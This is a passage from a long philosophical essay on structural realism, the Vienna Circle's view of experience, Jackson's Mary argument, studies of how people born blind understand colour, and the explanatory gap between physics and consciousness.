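Energy is also conserved. Fresnel supposed that the ether is denser in glass but equally stiff, and on that supposition the energy balance is (*I*² − *R*²) sin *r* cos *i* = *X*² sin *i* cos *r*. Dividing this by equation (1) gives

(2) (*I* − *R*) sin *r* cos *i* = *X* sin *i* cos *r*.

If we replace *X* with *I* + *R* in equation (2) and solve for *R*/*I*, we get Fresnel's result.

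In Maxwell's theory of the 1860s, light is a wave of electric and magnetic fields, and no solid has to move. The letters now stand for electric field strengths. The electric field is parallel to the surface and must match on both sides, which gives equation (1) again. The part of the magnetic field along the surface must match too. In each wave the magnetic field is proportional to the electric field multiplied by the refractive index, which is about 1 for air and *n* for glass, so (*I* − *R*) cos *i* = *nX* cos *r*. By the law of refraction, *n* = sin *i* / sin *r*. Substituting this and multiplying by sin *r* gives equation (2), letter for letter.

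For ordinary glass *n* is about 1.5. If light arrives at 60°, then sin *r* = 0.866/1.5 = 0.577, so *r* is about 35.3°. For light vibrating parallel to the surface, *R*/*I* = −sin 24.7° / sin 95.3° = −0.42. The square is 0.18, so the glass reflects about 18 per cent of this light. The tangent formula gives only about 0.2 per cent for the other polarisation. A physicist can calculate and test both percentages without deciding whether there is an ether.

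Henri Poincaré had already argued in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) that the equations remain true because they express real relations, while words such as "motion" and "electric current" only name images that we put in place of objects hidden from us. Worrall revived this idea. In his view, Fresnel was completely wrong about what light is, but Fresnel's success was no miracle because he was right about the structure of light.

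The equations alone would not have predicted anything, since somebody has to connect *R* with the brightness of a reflection, as Stathis Psillos objected. In *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, Frigg and Votsis (2011) answer that Worrall always meant to keep a theory's observable content along with its equations. That is a fair reading, but it means Worrall never thought that we know only structure.

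### Two routes to the epistemic view

Worrall defends a form of epistemic structural realism, the view that we can know the structure of the unobservable world but not its intrinsic nature. Psillos calls Worrall's route the downward path because it starts from full scientific theories and removes everything except observable content and structure. On this version, we can know all about observable things such as rabbits and thermometer readings, and only our knowledge of unobservable things such as electrons is limited to structure.

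The upward path starts from perception. Bertrand Russell took it in the 1920s, and the American philosopher Grover Maxwell, who coined the name "structural realism" in 1968, later did the same. They held that we are directly aware only of our own experiences. On this view, even ordinary objects such as rabbits are unobservable, and we know only the structure of the whole external world.

Russell's principle that different percepts have different causes still allows different causes to produce the same percept, in which case the world has distinctions that perception misses. Inferring that the structure of percepts exactly matches the structure of their causes requires the converse principle, that different causes produce different percepts, or something stronger. Frigg and Votsis defend both principles on practical grounds. If a tiger looked different every time, nobody could learn to run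 away from tigers, and if smiling looked the same as crying, nobody could respond properly to other people's moods.

Psillos objects that the first principle alone is too weak to yield knowledge of the world's structure, while the two together rule out any mismatch between the world and our perceptions. Votsis replies that an exact match is only the ideal and that we can have knowledge without reaching it. He needs this reply because the converse principle is false for the physics of light. A suitable mixture of red and green light looks just like pure yellow light, and people discovered the difference with prisms. The tiger argument supports a rough match in matters that affect survival, but it gives little reason to expect one inside an atom.

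Poincaré's third argument, which resembles Schlick's, is that people can share only the relations among their sensations or, as Carnap insisted, only the structure of those relations. Frigg and Votsis stress that this shows at most that if we share any knowledge of the external world, it is structural. A realist must add that we do have such knowledge.

### Structure without things

In 1998 James Ladyman argued that the epistemic view does not solve Worrall's problem. A Ramsey sentence leaves out the word "ether" but still implies that something plays the ether's role, so anyone who believed Fresnel's theory in that form would have made the same commitment. Ladyman instead proposed changing our account of what exists. In his ontic structural realism, structure is fundamental and there are no hidden natures behind it.

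His other main reason came from quantum physics. Tossing two coins has four equally likely outcomes, because heads on the first and tails on the second is a different outcome from the reverse. But if two photons can each be in either of two states with the same energy, then in thermal equilibrium there are only three equally likely cases: both in the first state, both in the second, or one in each. Swapping the photons does not produce a new case, as though there were no fact about which photon is which.

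The two electrons in a helium atom in its lowest energy state raise a similar question. Their spins are opposite in whatever direction one measures them, but neither electron has a definite spin of its own beforehand. Physicists ascribe exactly the same properties and relations to both. Leibniz held that no two things can have all their properties in common. In 1988 Steven French and Michael Redhead concluded that either electrons are not individuals or each has a bare "thisness" that no experiment could reveal, and physics is compatible with both views.

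Ladyman thought that a realist who cannot say whether electrons are individuals has little reason to insist on believing in them as objects. In *Remodelling structural realism*, French and Ladyman (2003) therefore propose to reconceive objects in structural terms. They hold that relations are more fundamental than objects, and that talk of separate particles is a convenient way to describe those relations. Ladyman and Don Ross later put the view more bluntly, writing "There are no things. Structure is all there is" (quoted in Konstantinou 2022, *The Metaphysics of Relations*).

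The argument from individuality is not conclusive. Anjan Chakravartty objects that one can raise the same question about chairs, and nobody stops believing in chairs because of it. In David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, particles always have definite positions, which could distinguish them. Simon Saunders offers another way to distinguish particles. An electron cannot have a spin opposite to its own, so where one spin is opposite to another, there must be two electrons. He concludes that the electrons are distinct because of a relation between them, without any hidden thisness.

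Saunders's argument weakens the case that physics leaves the matter open, but it also makes the distinctness of things depend on relations, which suits a structuralist. Together these arguments support a moderate view better than the claim that there are no things. Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam hold that objects exist but that all their properties are relations to other objects, and that neither objects nor relations are more fundamental.

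A more recent argument starts from the fact that a quantum system can usually be divided into parts in many ways, each giving a different list of things. *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory*, a December 2025 paper, concludes that realists should commit themselves to the algebra of observables (the rules by which measurable quantities combine) and treat the list of things as secondary.

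Ladyman and his colleagues also use "structure" to mean more than a pattern of what happens. In *Ontic Structural Realism and Modality*, Berenstain and Ladyman include natural necessity, or what must happen and what would happen in other circumstances. For example, Newton explained why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. Physicists have since replaced his theory of gravity but kept this explanation and his conclusions about what the Moon would do if things were different. This necessity goes beyond the bare pattern that Newman aimed his objection at. Worrall rejects natural necessity, and the Vienna authors wanted to remove it from the concept of cause.

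### Can we separate structure from nature?

Psillos argues that describing how a thing is structured is already saying what it is. In his view, once a physicist has stated an electron's mass and charge and the laws that govern them, there is no further "nature" she could fail to know. He thinks talk of such natures belongs with the forms and substances of medieval philosophy. If he is right, epistemic structural realism places no limit on what science can know, and its defenders are ordinary realists.

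In *How Not to Be a Realist*, Votsis (2012) argues the reverse, that if structure is all there is to know about electrons, ordinary realists have become structural realists. Psillos would answer that he means concrete structure, which includes knowing that a certain quantity is charge, whereas his opponents mean only the abstract pattern. Votsis gives the example of Newton's law of gravity and Coulomb's law of electrical force. In both, the force is proportional to the product of two quantities divided by the square of a distance, so the laws have the same form, except that charges can be negative. We can still easily tell them apart because we measure mass with a balance and charge with an electrometer.

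This shows that physicists don't need insight into the inner nature of charge. But using an electrometer connects the pattern to something in the world, much as the coordinating definitions of the Vienna manifesto do, and is not a way of learning a pattern. So Psillos is right that we know more than abstract structure, though this additional knowledge does not reveal a hidden nature, as Votsis correctly holds.

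Psillos also tried to name non-structural parts of Fresnel's theory that survived, including the conservation of energy. Votsis answers that this principle states a mathematical relation between masses and velocities, both of which we can measure. We can measure them for billiard balls, but nobody ever measured them for the ether. A better answer is that the surviving part is a balance between the squares of amplitudes, which physicists could reinterpret as the energy of a field.

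The Fresnel case raises a different difficulty for Worrall. He counts the claim that light is a vibration in an elastic solid as a mistake about the nature of light. But being an elastic solid means resisting bending and squeezing in certain ways, and those are relations. Such a solid should normally also carry waves of compression, like sound, and nobody found any in light. Fresnel was therefore wrong about some of the structure too, and the part that survived was the part his successful predictions depended on. Votsis could accept this, because he holds that we should believe in structure for its predictive success and not merely for its survival. But then the important distinction is between the parts of a theory that contributed to its predictive success and those that did not, which leaves open whether all the contributing parts are structural.

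### When the structure changes

The Fresnel case is unusually neat because physicists kept the equations unchanged. More often, an old equation survives only as an approximation. Newton's formula for momentum, *mv*, becomes *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) in relativity, where *c* is the speed of light. At the speed of a jet airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion. Worrall thinks this kind of continuity is enough, since it lets us say Newton had the structure approximately right.

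Redhead, who is sympathetic to structural realism, doubts that this always works. In classical physics, multiplying a position *x* by a momentum *p* gives the same result in either order. In quantum mechanics, *xp* − *px* equals *iħ*, where *i* here is the square root of −1 and *ħ* is a very small constant. The difference has no practical effect on a football. But the order either changes the result or it doesn't, and it is hard to see how a theory could be approximately right about that.

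The structure of a theory sometimes survives even when the substance it posits turns out not to exist. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. They grouped burning, breathing and the rusting of metals together and treated smelting as the reverse process, as chemists who explain these processes by oxygen also do.

Even where equations survive a change of theory, physicists may have kept them for convenience. They have good reason to reuse mathematics that works and to reject new theories that fail to reproduce old results. Stemeroff (2022) cites Psillos's warning that the retention of structure might be only a practical feature of how scientists work. The approximations do show that the old predictions were nearly right, but constructive empiricists, who suspend judgement on everything unobservable, accept that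 too. Worrall's position requires the surviving equations to describe something behind the observations, and the history of science is compatible with this but does not establish it.

Some recent defences make weaker claims. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) defends the claim that whenever present physics can successfully distinguish what happens in two regions of space-time, future physics will also be able to do so. This is much safer than Worrall's claim because it concerns what physicists can tell apart, not the hidden causes of the differences. It still carries some risk, since new theories sometimes lose successes of old ones.

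The ontic view faces a related problem. If the world is the structure our best theory describes, it seems to become a different structure each time physicists change the theory. *Cosmology as Representation* (2026) objects that defenders of the ontic view tend to identify the world's structure with the mathematics of the best current theory, as if that theory were uniquely privileged. Ladyman and Lorenzetti, in *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*, connect the ontic view with "effective realism", which limits belief in a theory to the range of conditions in which it works. The structure in Newton's theory could then be real at the scale of planets even though another theory applies elsewhere. This version of the ontic view is more cautious, but it is also further from a final account of what the world consists of.

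### Relations without things

Chakravartty and many others argue that structure cannot be all there is, because relations require things that stand in them. A debt, for example, requires a debtor and a creditor.

Defenders of the ontic view have three replies to the objection that relations need things to relate. First, they can say that we understand "larger than" without thinking of any particular things. This is true of the concept, but it does not show that the relation could occur in the world with nothing larger than anything else. Second, they can say that the things in a relation are always structures themselves, as an atom is an arrangement of particles, with no lowest level. This is logically possible, but there is little evidence for it. Third, they can follow Esfeld and Lam and accept things that have no nature apart from their relations. Russell had already objected in 1903 that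 things must be something in themselves to be anything at all, but this assumes that they have intrinsic natures, which is the point in dispute. The third reply meets the original objection best, but it gives up the claim that there are no things.

A structure with nothing in it also looks like a mathematical object. Van Fraassen argues that the radical version of structural realism removes the difference between physics and pure mathematics. French calls this the collapse problem. In *The universal theory of structure*, which *Synthese* accepted in December 2025, Hamlin accepts the collapse and identifies the physical universe with a mathematical structure that exists in its own right. This position is consistent, but it leaves open why we live in this structure rather than one of the countless others that mathematicians describe.

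Chakravartty similarly asks why the charge of an electron always occurs with the same mass if there is no object to hold the two together. Ladyman and Ross treat such facts as basic and think that further speculation goes beyond science. In *Ontic Structural Realism and the Case of the Missing Kantian Residue*, van der Merwe (2025) suggests that something beyond structure exists and is responsible for these regularities, but that we can know nothing else about it. It is unclear how this helps, since we could just as well ask why the unknown something produces electrons with this mass and not another.

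### Four differences from the Vienna position

The table compares these views with that of the manifesto.

| | Vienna, 1929 | Epistemic, from perception | Epistemic, from theory change | Ontic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Motive** | Shared knowledge despite private experience | Knowledge of a world we perceive only indirectly | Success of theories that scientists abandoned | Theory change and quantum physics |
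| **Scope** | All of science | Everything outside the mind | Unobservable things | Physics, or all of science |
| **Hidden nature** | A meaningless question | Real but unknowable | Unknowable, if there is one | Does not exist |
| **Experienced qualities** | Experience, not knowledge | We know them directly | No settled view | Part of the structure, or nothing |

Worrall retreated from full realism because physicists have revised their theories, whereas Carnap restricted science to structure because people cannot compare their sensations directly. Each reason would stand even if the other failed. The history of physics therefore cannot support or refute the 1929 position, and the privacy of experience does not support Worrall's.

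The Vienna restriction also covers much more than Worrall's. Worrall thinks we can know a village or a rabbit fully, whereas the manifesto limits even economics and history to structure. Russell and Grover Maxwell are closer to the Vienna position, since they apply the limit to everything outside the mind. Defenders of the ontic view disagree about its scope. Ladyman and Ross extend it to sciences such as biology, while *Moderate Ontic Structural Realism about the Nature of Spacetime* (Luty 2026) examines a version that concerns only space-time.

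Both kinds of structural realist take the question of hidden natures seriously, but they answer it differently. The Vienna authors refused to answer it because no experience could count for or against either side. The current debate gives them some support, since no experiment distinguishes an unknowable nature from a non-existent one, and van der Merwe reports that some commentators think the debate about the ontic view has reached a stalemate. *What Naturalness Measures*, a June 2026 cosmology paper, defends the epistemic view and does not adopt the ontic one because we could never find out whether reality is ultimately structural. It adds that physics loses nothing if we leave the question open. The Vienna authors would have agreed about physics but denied that there was a question to leave open. That stronger claim depends on their principle that a sentence without a possible test has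 no meaning, which a stalemate does not establish. Carnap later took a milder line. In *Carnap on theoretical terms*, Friedman argues that Carnap used Ramsey sentences to stay neutral between realism and its rivals, and that he succeeded.

The views differ most on experienced qualities. Worrall's argument does not depend on them, because a physicist can check Fresnel's equations with a light meter. If the ontic view covers everything, the redness one sees in a poppy must either be part of the structure or not exist. Those who start from perception give the opposite answer to the manifesto's. Russell held that the qualities of our own percepts are the only things we know as more than structure, and that all our knowledge of the external world depends on them. Frigg and Votsis include the same idea in their summary of the argument from perception, as the premise that we have both structural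 and non-structural knowledge of our perceptions. They call this premise uncontroversial, but it would have been highly controversial in Vienna. The philosopher Peter Unger went further in 1979 and argued that experienced qualities are the non-structural part of reality.

The manifesto and Russell began from much the same observation, that nobody can convey the quality of an experience in words. The manifesto concluded that having the experience is not knowledge, whereas Russell concluded only that it is not the kind of knowledge physics contains. In *The Analysis of Matter* he wrote that a man who can see knows things that a blind man cannot, although the blind man can know the whole of physics. The manifesto's position also allowed that a blind man could learn all of physics, but denied that seeing would give him any further knowledge.

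## What a blind person can know about colour

Philosophers have imagined scientists who know all of physics, as the blind man might, and asked whether they would still have anything to learn. Psychologists have asked people born blind what they know about colour.

In 1925 the British philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could see the structure of atoms. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, Broad writes that the archangel would know the exact structure of ammonia and could predict its effects on the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerves. But the archangel could not know that these changes come with the peculiar smell of ammonia "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself".

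Schlick would have objected that being told about a smell is very different from smelling it. If someone tells the archangel that ammonia smells more like vinegar than like roses, he learns only where the smell belongs among other smells.

A physicalist, who thinks that everything is physical, can simply reply that the archangel would know the smell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* points out that the discussion then seems to be stuck.

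### Mary and the tomato

In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant neurophysiologist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned about the world from black-and-white television. She knows everything physical that happens when people see a ripe tomato or the sky, from the wavelengths that reach the retina to the movements of the vocal cords when somebody says "The sky is blue". Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something when she left the room and saw a red tomato. Anyone who says she already knew it has to explain why she seems to learn something.

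Jackson's argument is known as the knowledge argument:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about human colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she learns a fact about human colour vision that she did not know before.
3. Therefore, some facts about human colour vision are not physical.

"Physical" here covers physiology, the causes and effects of every brain state, and even the results of experiments on perception, as long as one can state them without words for what experiences are like. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a physicalist has to reject one of them. It doesn't help to object that Mary could never exist. The psychologist Knut Nordby specialised in colour vision and saw no colours at all.

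Daniel Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything. If her friends tried to trick her with a blue banana, he argues, she could scan her own brain, notice that it is in the state that blue things produce, and detect the trick. But this shows only that she could work out which colour she is seeing. If she thinks "So this is blue", she is connecting her old knowledge with something she has just encountered. Dennett needs the stronger claim that complete physical knowledge would have let her imagine blue beforehand. That is hard to believe, and even harder in the manifesto's case of a blind man, whose visual system may never have produced any experience.

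### An experience but not knowledge

Schlick and Carnap would accept that Mary has a new experience but deny that she gains knowledge by having it. On Schlick's account, she knows something only when she recognizes the colour, for example as the colour of another tomato or as the one people call "red". She could have found out either of these things in her room by pointing an instrument at the tomatoes. Carnap would ask which sentence she can now assert that she could not assert before. "I am seeing red" ascribes a bodily state to her, and she already knew all about that state. If she says "Seeing red is like *this*" and insists that she does not mean the bodily state, Carnap would answer that nobody else can test her sentence, so it means nothing to anyone else.

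The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin describes a case that gives the Vienna authors some support. Marianna also grows up without colours, but before her release she sees abstract paintings, red chairs and blue tables, though no bananas or pictures of the sky. Somebody shows her a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, and she wonders which of them looks to her the way the sky looks to other people. She may guess wrong, even though she has now experienced all four colours. So having an experience is different from knowing which experience it is. When she sees the sky, the Vienna authors can say that she learns only which slide matches it, which she could also have learned from an instrument.

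The Vienna authors' denial is less convincing for what Marianna gained from the paintings. Before she saw any colours, she might have wondered whether red looked like some unusual shade of grey. Afterwards she can rule that out, and William Lycan takes ruling out possibilities as a sign that a person has gained information. The Vienna authors would have to say that her earlier question was not about anything. Schlick could hardly have said this after 1935, when he allowed that a person might have a language she used only with herself.

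In 1958 Feigl, Schlick's former student, asked what a seeing person knows that a person blind from birth could not know. He imagined a Martian who could predict everything people say and do at an armistice commemoration, but who had no compassion or piety. The Martian would lack the imagery and empathy that depend on having had such feelings. One can accept that the Martian lacks these and still disagree about whether they are knowledge.

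Mary's case is a bigger problem for Carnap and Neurath than for most physicalists today. Owen Flanagan distinguishes the claim that everything is physical from the claim that the language of the physical sciences can express everything physical. He thinks Mary's case may refute the claim about language without refuting the claim about what exists. Carnap's physicalism was a claim about language, so he had to deny that Mary learns anything only her new experience could teach her. A present-day physicalist can admit that she does and say that what she learns is a physical fact no lecture could convey. But it then becomes harder to explain what makes a fact physical.

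### Abilities, acquaintance and old facts

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow agree with the Vienna authors that Mary learns no new fact, but they think she gains a kind of knowledge. She becomes able to imagine red, remember it and recognize it by sight. In Lewis's words, "It isn't knowing-that. It's knowing-how." Someone who learns to ride a bicycle also gains something, without necessarily learning new facts about bicycles. Lewis argued that the only alternative was that experience provides a special kind of information, which would be incompatible with physicalism. He thought abilities could explain everything this information was supposed to explain.

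Earl Conee replied that knowing what a colour looks like and being able to imagine it can each occur without the other. Someone who cannot picture colours still knows what green looks like while she is staring at something green. Conee also imagines Martha, who can picture any shade midway between two shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but somebody tells her that it is midway between burgundy red and fire red. She is now able to imagine cherry red, but she doesn't know what it looks like until she imagines it.

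Coleman (2009) argues in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* that Mary has to know what red is like before she can acquire the relevant abilities, so her knowledge cannot consist in them. If so, a better list of abilities would not help Lewis. I think Brian Loar's objection is even harder to answer. Mary can reason with what she has learned, as in "If seeing red is like this, then it is not like that." Only something that can be true or false can follow "if", and an ability, such as the ability to ride a bicycle, is neither true nor false.

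Conee thinks that Mary becomes acquainted with red, as one becomes acquainted with a city by visiting it. He regards acquaintance as a third kind of knowledge, distinct from knowing facts and having abilities. Mary already knew all the facts about the quality, including when people experience it, but now she has encountered it in the most direct way possible.

Conee's reply is the closest to the manifesto. If acquaintance is just having the experience, nobody has denied that Mary gains it, and Conee disagrees with Schlick only about whether to call it knowledge. If acquaintance is more than that, Conee has to say what Mary knows, which is hard to do without mentioning a fact. Brie Gertler adds that a physicalist cannot explain why the most direct way to know a quality of experience is to have it. Having a physical property is not always enough to know about it, since patients can have high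 blood pressure for years without noticing.

Most physicalists accept that Mary gains factual knowledge but deny that she learns a new fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with John, who has forgotten that he is John. He knows that John is in Amsterdam but believes that he himself is in Venice. When he realizes "I am in Amsterdam", he learns something, but the fact that makes his new belief true is one he already knew in another way. Similarly, Mary already knew all about the brain state that red things produce, and now she can also think about it by having it or imagining it. On this view, the argument seems convincing because nobody can reason from the scientific way of thinking about the state to the new one.

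I think this is the physicalist's best reply, but Mary's case differs from John's. We can end John's ignorance by telling him who he is. Mary already knows who and where she is, and nothing we tell her helps. When someone knows the same thing in two ways, a fuller description can often connect them. In Jackson's example, we can't deduce that water covers most of the planet from the premise that H₂O does, unless we add that H₂O is the clear, almost tasteless stuff in lakes and oceans that people call "water". Mary has the fullest possible physical description and still cannot deduce what red looks like.

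A physicalist can answer that we do not think of red as whatever fits a certain description, so no description could make the connection. David Chalmers doubts that this is enough, because the new concept has to explain why Mary's knowledge increases, and he suspects that any concept that can do so will involve something non-physical. To answer him, physicalists need a purely physical account of the concept that also explains why acquiring it seems like a discovery.

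### Jackson changes his mind

Jackson gave up the argument in the late 1990s and became a physicalist. In 1982 he had held that the brain causes the qualities of experience but that they have no physical effects. That position is awkward, because it implies that when Mary says "So that's what red looks like!", the redness she experiences does not help cause her lips to move.

Jackson now thinks that having an experience is just representing the world as a certain way, for instance a tomato as having a certain property. If so, the word "this" in "seeing red is like *this*" does not refer to any further quality of the experience. By 2003 he had concluded that Mary gains only the abilities that Lewis and Nemirow described, though he could not see how anyone could have known they were right without this view of experience.

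Jackson thus ended up closer to Carnap, who also thought that Mary's "this" had nothing left to refer to. But Jackson's new view does not clearly imply that Mary gains abilities. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he could equally have said that she only seems to make progress. Torin Alter argues that one can restate the knowledge argument in terms of representation. Even if seeing red is a way of representing tomatoes, Mary can still wonder what it is like to represent them that way.

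### How people born blind rank colours

The National Eye Institute (2021) reports a common belief, dating back to John Locke, that people born blind could learn that tomatoes are red but never really understand colour. Psychologists have tested this mainly by asking people how similar colours are.

Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, had people rank all 36 pairs of nine colour names from most to least similar. A computer program then placed the names on a map so that the distances between them matched the rankings as closely as possible. Sighted people's rankings produced a circle that runs from red through orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue and purple to violet, which is next to red.

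An early report on this research covered 14 sighted people, 11 colour-blind people and 6 people blind from birth. *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics* (Marmor, 1978) reports that the blind people's rankings put the warm colours in one cluster and the cool colours in another, with almost no trace of a circle. In the published version, all the blind participants fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision, though some overlapped with the colour-blind.

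When the colour-blind participants ranked colour names, their rankings produced the normal circle. When they ranked actual colours, the circle collapsed along the line from red to green. They had apparently learned from other people that red and green are very different, although they could hardly see the difference themselves. One participant, who had no ordinary colour vision because a rare condition left only the eye's rods working, also came fairly close to the normal ranking of names.

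Marmor tested more blind people and got a better result. She gave the same 36 pairs, in print or braille, to 48 students. The early-blind group had lost all sight by the age of six months, and the late-blind group at around 15.

| | Sighted | Late blind | Early blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Variation in rankings that the group's map explains | 79% | 72% | 44% |
| Students for whom the map explains more than half | 16 | 15 | 7 |
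| Students who said they thought of a rainbow or colour wheel | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Students who said they did not | 3 | 9 | 10 |

All three groups produced the circle. The early-blind group differed only in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet. But the map explained 83 per cent of the variation in one early-blind student's rankings and only 8 per cent in another's. Even the students who had not thought of a rainbow or colour wheel produced a circle as a group. Early-blind students said they had learned about colours from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress.

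Marmor suggests that six blind participants may have been too few to show the range of what blind people know, which is plausible given how much her own participants varied. In 2018 Armin Saysani and two colleagues compared blind and sighted people again. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites that study and the older ones as evidence that blind and sighted adults share knowledge of which colours are similar.

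Blind people do not share all of sighted people's associations with colour, and some that they do share are weaker. Saysani (2019), in *How the Blind Hear Colour*, asked people to match tones of different pitch to colour names. Blind people chose much the same tones as sighted people, except that they did not distinguish red from green. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people also think red is heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

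### Bananas, cars and fairy-tale books

In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues studied whether blind people understand why things have the colours they do. They tested 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. Participants said what colour an object was, why it was that colour, and how likely two objects of that kind were to have the same colour (Indiana Public Media, *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color*, 2022).

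The blind participants were less likely than the sighted to know that bananas are yellow, but both groups agreed that two bananas are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. The blind participants also gave coherent explanations, even for wrong answers, such as one participant's sensible reason for thinking that polar bears were black. The groups made similar judgements about invented objects from an imaginary island. Barratt, a writer for the British Psychological Society, reports that the researchers think both groups have similar intuitive theories of colour, which they can apply to new situations.

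Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people to guess how many colours each of 60 kinds of manufactured objects would have. In half of the objects, colours serve a purpose. For example, they attract children to a fairy-tale book, but an instruction manual doesn't need them. On average, a blind person's guesses had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted person's guesses, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Both groups guessed more colours for the objects in which colours serve a purpose. One sighted person explained that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind person said that such books are for children and colours get a child's attention.

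People can therefore learn without sight which colours are warm or cool, the rough order of the hues, and which kinds of things usually have the same colour. They are less likely to learn the order of neighbouring shades or the colours of particular things. They also may not use what they have learned. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Andrew Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups.

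### Why a perfect score would not settle the dispute

These experiments count against Locke's view and support the manifesto's claim that people can communicate relations among colours. But they do not show whether blind people lack some further knowledge. We could correct their mistakes by explaining that gold lies between orange and yellow, or that polar bears are white. Jackson had a different kind of ignorance in mind, since Mary already knew all such things in her room.

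Correct answers do not settle the question either. The rankings of colour names did not even distinguish colour-blind people from others, so they cannot show what it is like for somebody to see red. When the text-only language model GPT-4 guessed how many colours objects have, its guesses correlated at about 0.5 on average with those of both blind and sighted people. Language evidently contains much of the information needed for such answers.

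Brain scans and interviews show differences between blind and sighted people. Alfonso Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that in people born blind, thinking about red activates the same areas as thinking about justice. Jonauskaite, Gierlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Non-visual colour*, found that colour was more abstract for people who had never seen it, although they had favourite colours. But Jackson and the Vienna authors both expected people who have seen red to differ from those who have not, and disagreed about whether the difference is one of knowledge.

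Marmor thought that blind people's colour words lack one part of their meaning. If they gained sight, they would not be able to point to the red things. The Vienna authors could reply that a blind person can already find the red things with an instrument that reads wavelengths aloud. Jackson's original argument allows for this, since Mary could identify every red thing before she had seen one. If a blind person answered every question about colour correctly, the Vienna authors would conclude that she lacked no knowledge of it, whereas Jackson in 1982 would have said that, like Mary in her room, she still lacked some.

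## The argument from structural physics to the explanatory gap

If Mary learns something when she first sees red, then complete physical knowledge leaves something out. Jackson's story does not explain why. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers has proposed an explanation that starts from the same premise as the Vienna Circle, that physics describes only structure. He argues that what it is like to see red is not a matter of structure. Philosophers already called this problem the explanatory gap, a term from a short paper about heat and pain.

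### Heat and pain

Joseph Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, compares two statements that look alike:

- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibres.

C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals. Philosophers use them as a stand-in for whatever state of the nervous system turns out to accompany pain.

Heat makes the mercury in a thermometer expand and some gases rise. Before anyone knew what heat was, Levine says, people thought of it simply as whatever caused these effects. Once physicists understand how moving molecules cause them, nothing about heat is left to explain.

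We can explain what pain does in much the same way. A pin breaks the skin and excites nerve endings, these excite the C-fibres, and the hand pulls back. But pain also feels a certain way, and nothing about the firing of C-fibres explains why it should feel that way rather than another. Levine makes the same point about colour. A ripe apple and a cucumber set off different processes in the eye and brain, but we can just as easily imagine each process accompanying the other's colour experience. Levine agrees that physicists have not explained why heat feels warm either, but he counts this as the same gap, because the feeling of warmth is also an experience.

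He took the contrast from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who drew a stronger conclusion from it. Kripke held that if heat is the motion of molecules, it could not have been anything else. When we seem to imagine heat without molecular motion, we are imagining something different that feels warm to us. The same explanation does not work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

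Levine did not draw the same conclusion, because what people can imagine depends on what they understand. As long as nobody understands why the firing of C-fibres should hurt, anyone can imagine it without the pain, even if the two are the same thing. He concluded only that physicalists have left something unexplained, not that physicalism is false.

Every explanation has to stop somewhere, so one could accept it as a basic fact that the firing of C-fibres hurts, much as physicists measure the gravitational constant without deriving it from any deeper law. Levine admits that he has no full theory of when a demand for explanation is reasonable. But physicalists expect basic facts at the lowest level and explanations everywhere above it. Consciousness occurs only in highly organised systems, so they would expect an explanation of why the firing of C-fibres hurts.

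Being able to predict pain from the statement "Pain is the firing of C-fibres" doesn't close the explanatory gap either. From this statement and the fact that Ben's C-fibres are firing, we can deduce that Ben is in pain. According to Carl Hempel, a younger ally of the Vienna Circle, we explain an event when we deduce it from general laws and the circumstances. Levine wants more than this, because the deduction relies on the connection between C-fibres and pain that we do not understand.

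### From structure only structure

Levine does not trace the gap to any general feature of physics. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, does. Torin Alter later put his reasoning into four lines, which Andrei Mărăşoiu (2020), in *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, quotes. In slightly different words, they are:

1. Every physical truth is purely structural.
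2. Anything we can deduce from purely structural truths is itself purely structural.
3. Some truths about consciousness are not purely structural.
4. Therefore, one cannot deduce every truth about consciousness from the complete physical truth.

"Structural" here covers how things are arranged in space and time and how the arrangement changes. "Deduce" means to work something out by reasoning, without further observation. Someone who knew the position and motion of every molecule in a valley could deduce that it contains a waterfall, because a waterfall is just water going over an edge. Chalmers thinks that digestion and reproduction can be deduced in the same way, but that experience cannot.

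If the argument works, future discoveries in physics will not close the gap, since they will only be discoveries of more structure. Many physicalists hope that such discoveries will close it. Thomas Nagel suggested that we may be in the position of the earliest Greek philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy. Mărăşoiu thinks the argument properly targets only physicalists with this hope, because the others either deny line 3 or accept line 4 and remain physicalists.

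Some physicalists compare consciousness to life, which vitalists once thought no physical process could explain. Chalmers replies that the vitalists doubted whether physical processes could make an organism grow, adapt and reproduce. Once biologists had shown how physical processes do this, hardly anyone believed there was anything else about life to explain. But after explaining everything a person does when she is in pain, we can still ask why it hurts.

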